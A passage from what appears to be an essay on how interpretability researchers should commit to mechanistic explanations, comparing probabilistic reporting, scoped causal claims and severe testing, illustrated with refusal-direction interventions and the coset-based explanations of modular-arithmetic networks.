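Someone who commits by degree can take that into account. Méloux and colleagues similarly want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates and report the uncertainty. Stated probabilities would also show that a whole explanation is less certain than its parts. If three independent claims are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 51%. But few researchers have measured how often their methods report false claims, and any probability given to "something nobody has proposed" is mostly a guess. A study by He and colleagues came closer to a justified figure by stating the risk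 of error for each claim that a small set of heads is enough, but it could do this because the claim was so narrow.

The last policy suits pragmatists. Its main advantage is that it makes the paper state where the explanation applies. Joshi and colleagues recommend similar care for all causal claims. If changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, a paper can claim that intervening on those activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it can't yet claim that this is the model's refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreak attempts. The risk is that readers will use the result for other purposes anyway. A direction that is reliable enough for monitoring a model might cause unexpected damage when used to edit it.

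The policies can lead to different beliefs about a real network. Stander and colleagues claimed that each neuron's weights are constant on cosets, which later work kept, and that neurons combine into a switch for each coset, which later work dropped. Chughtai and colleagues' explanation implied neither claim, so someone who committed only to what the two explanations shared would have rejected both.

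The claim about weights had passed a severe test, because the weights of the vast majority of neurons varied so little within cosets that chance isn't a plausible explanation. The interventions that supported the claim about switches weren't a severe test, because they gave the same results in networks that have no useful cosets. So the severe-test policy would have separated the two claims correctly, although nobody knew how weak the interventions were as a test until Wu and colleagues ran them on those networks.
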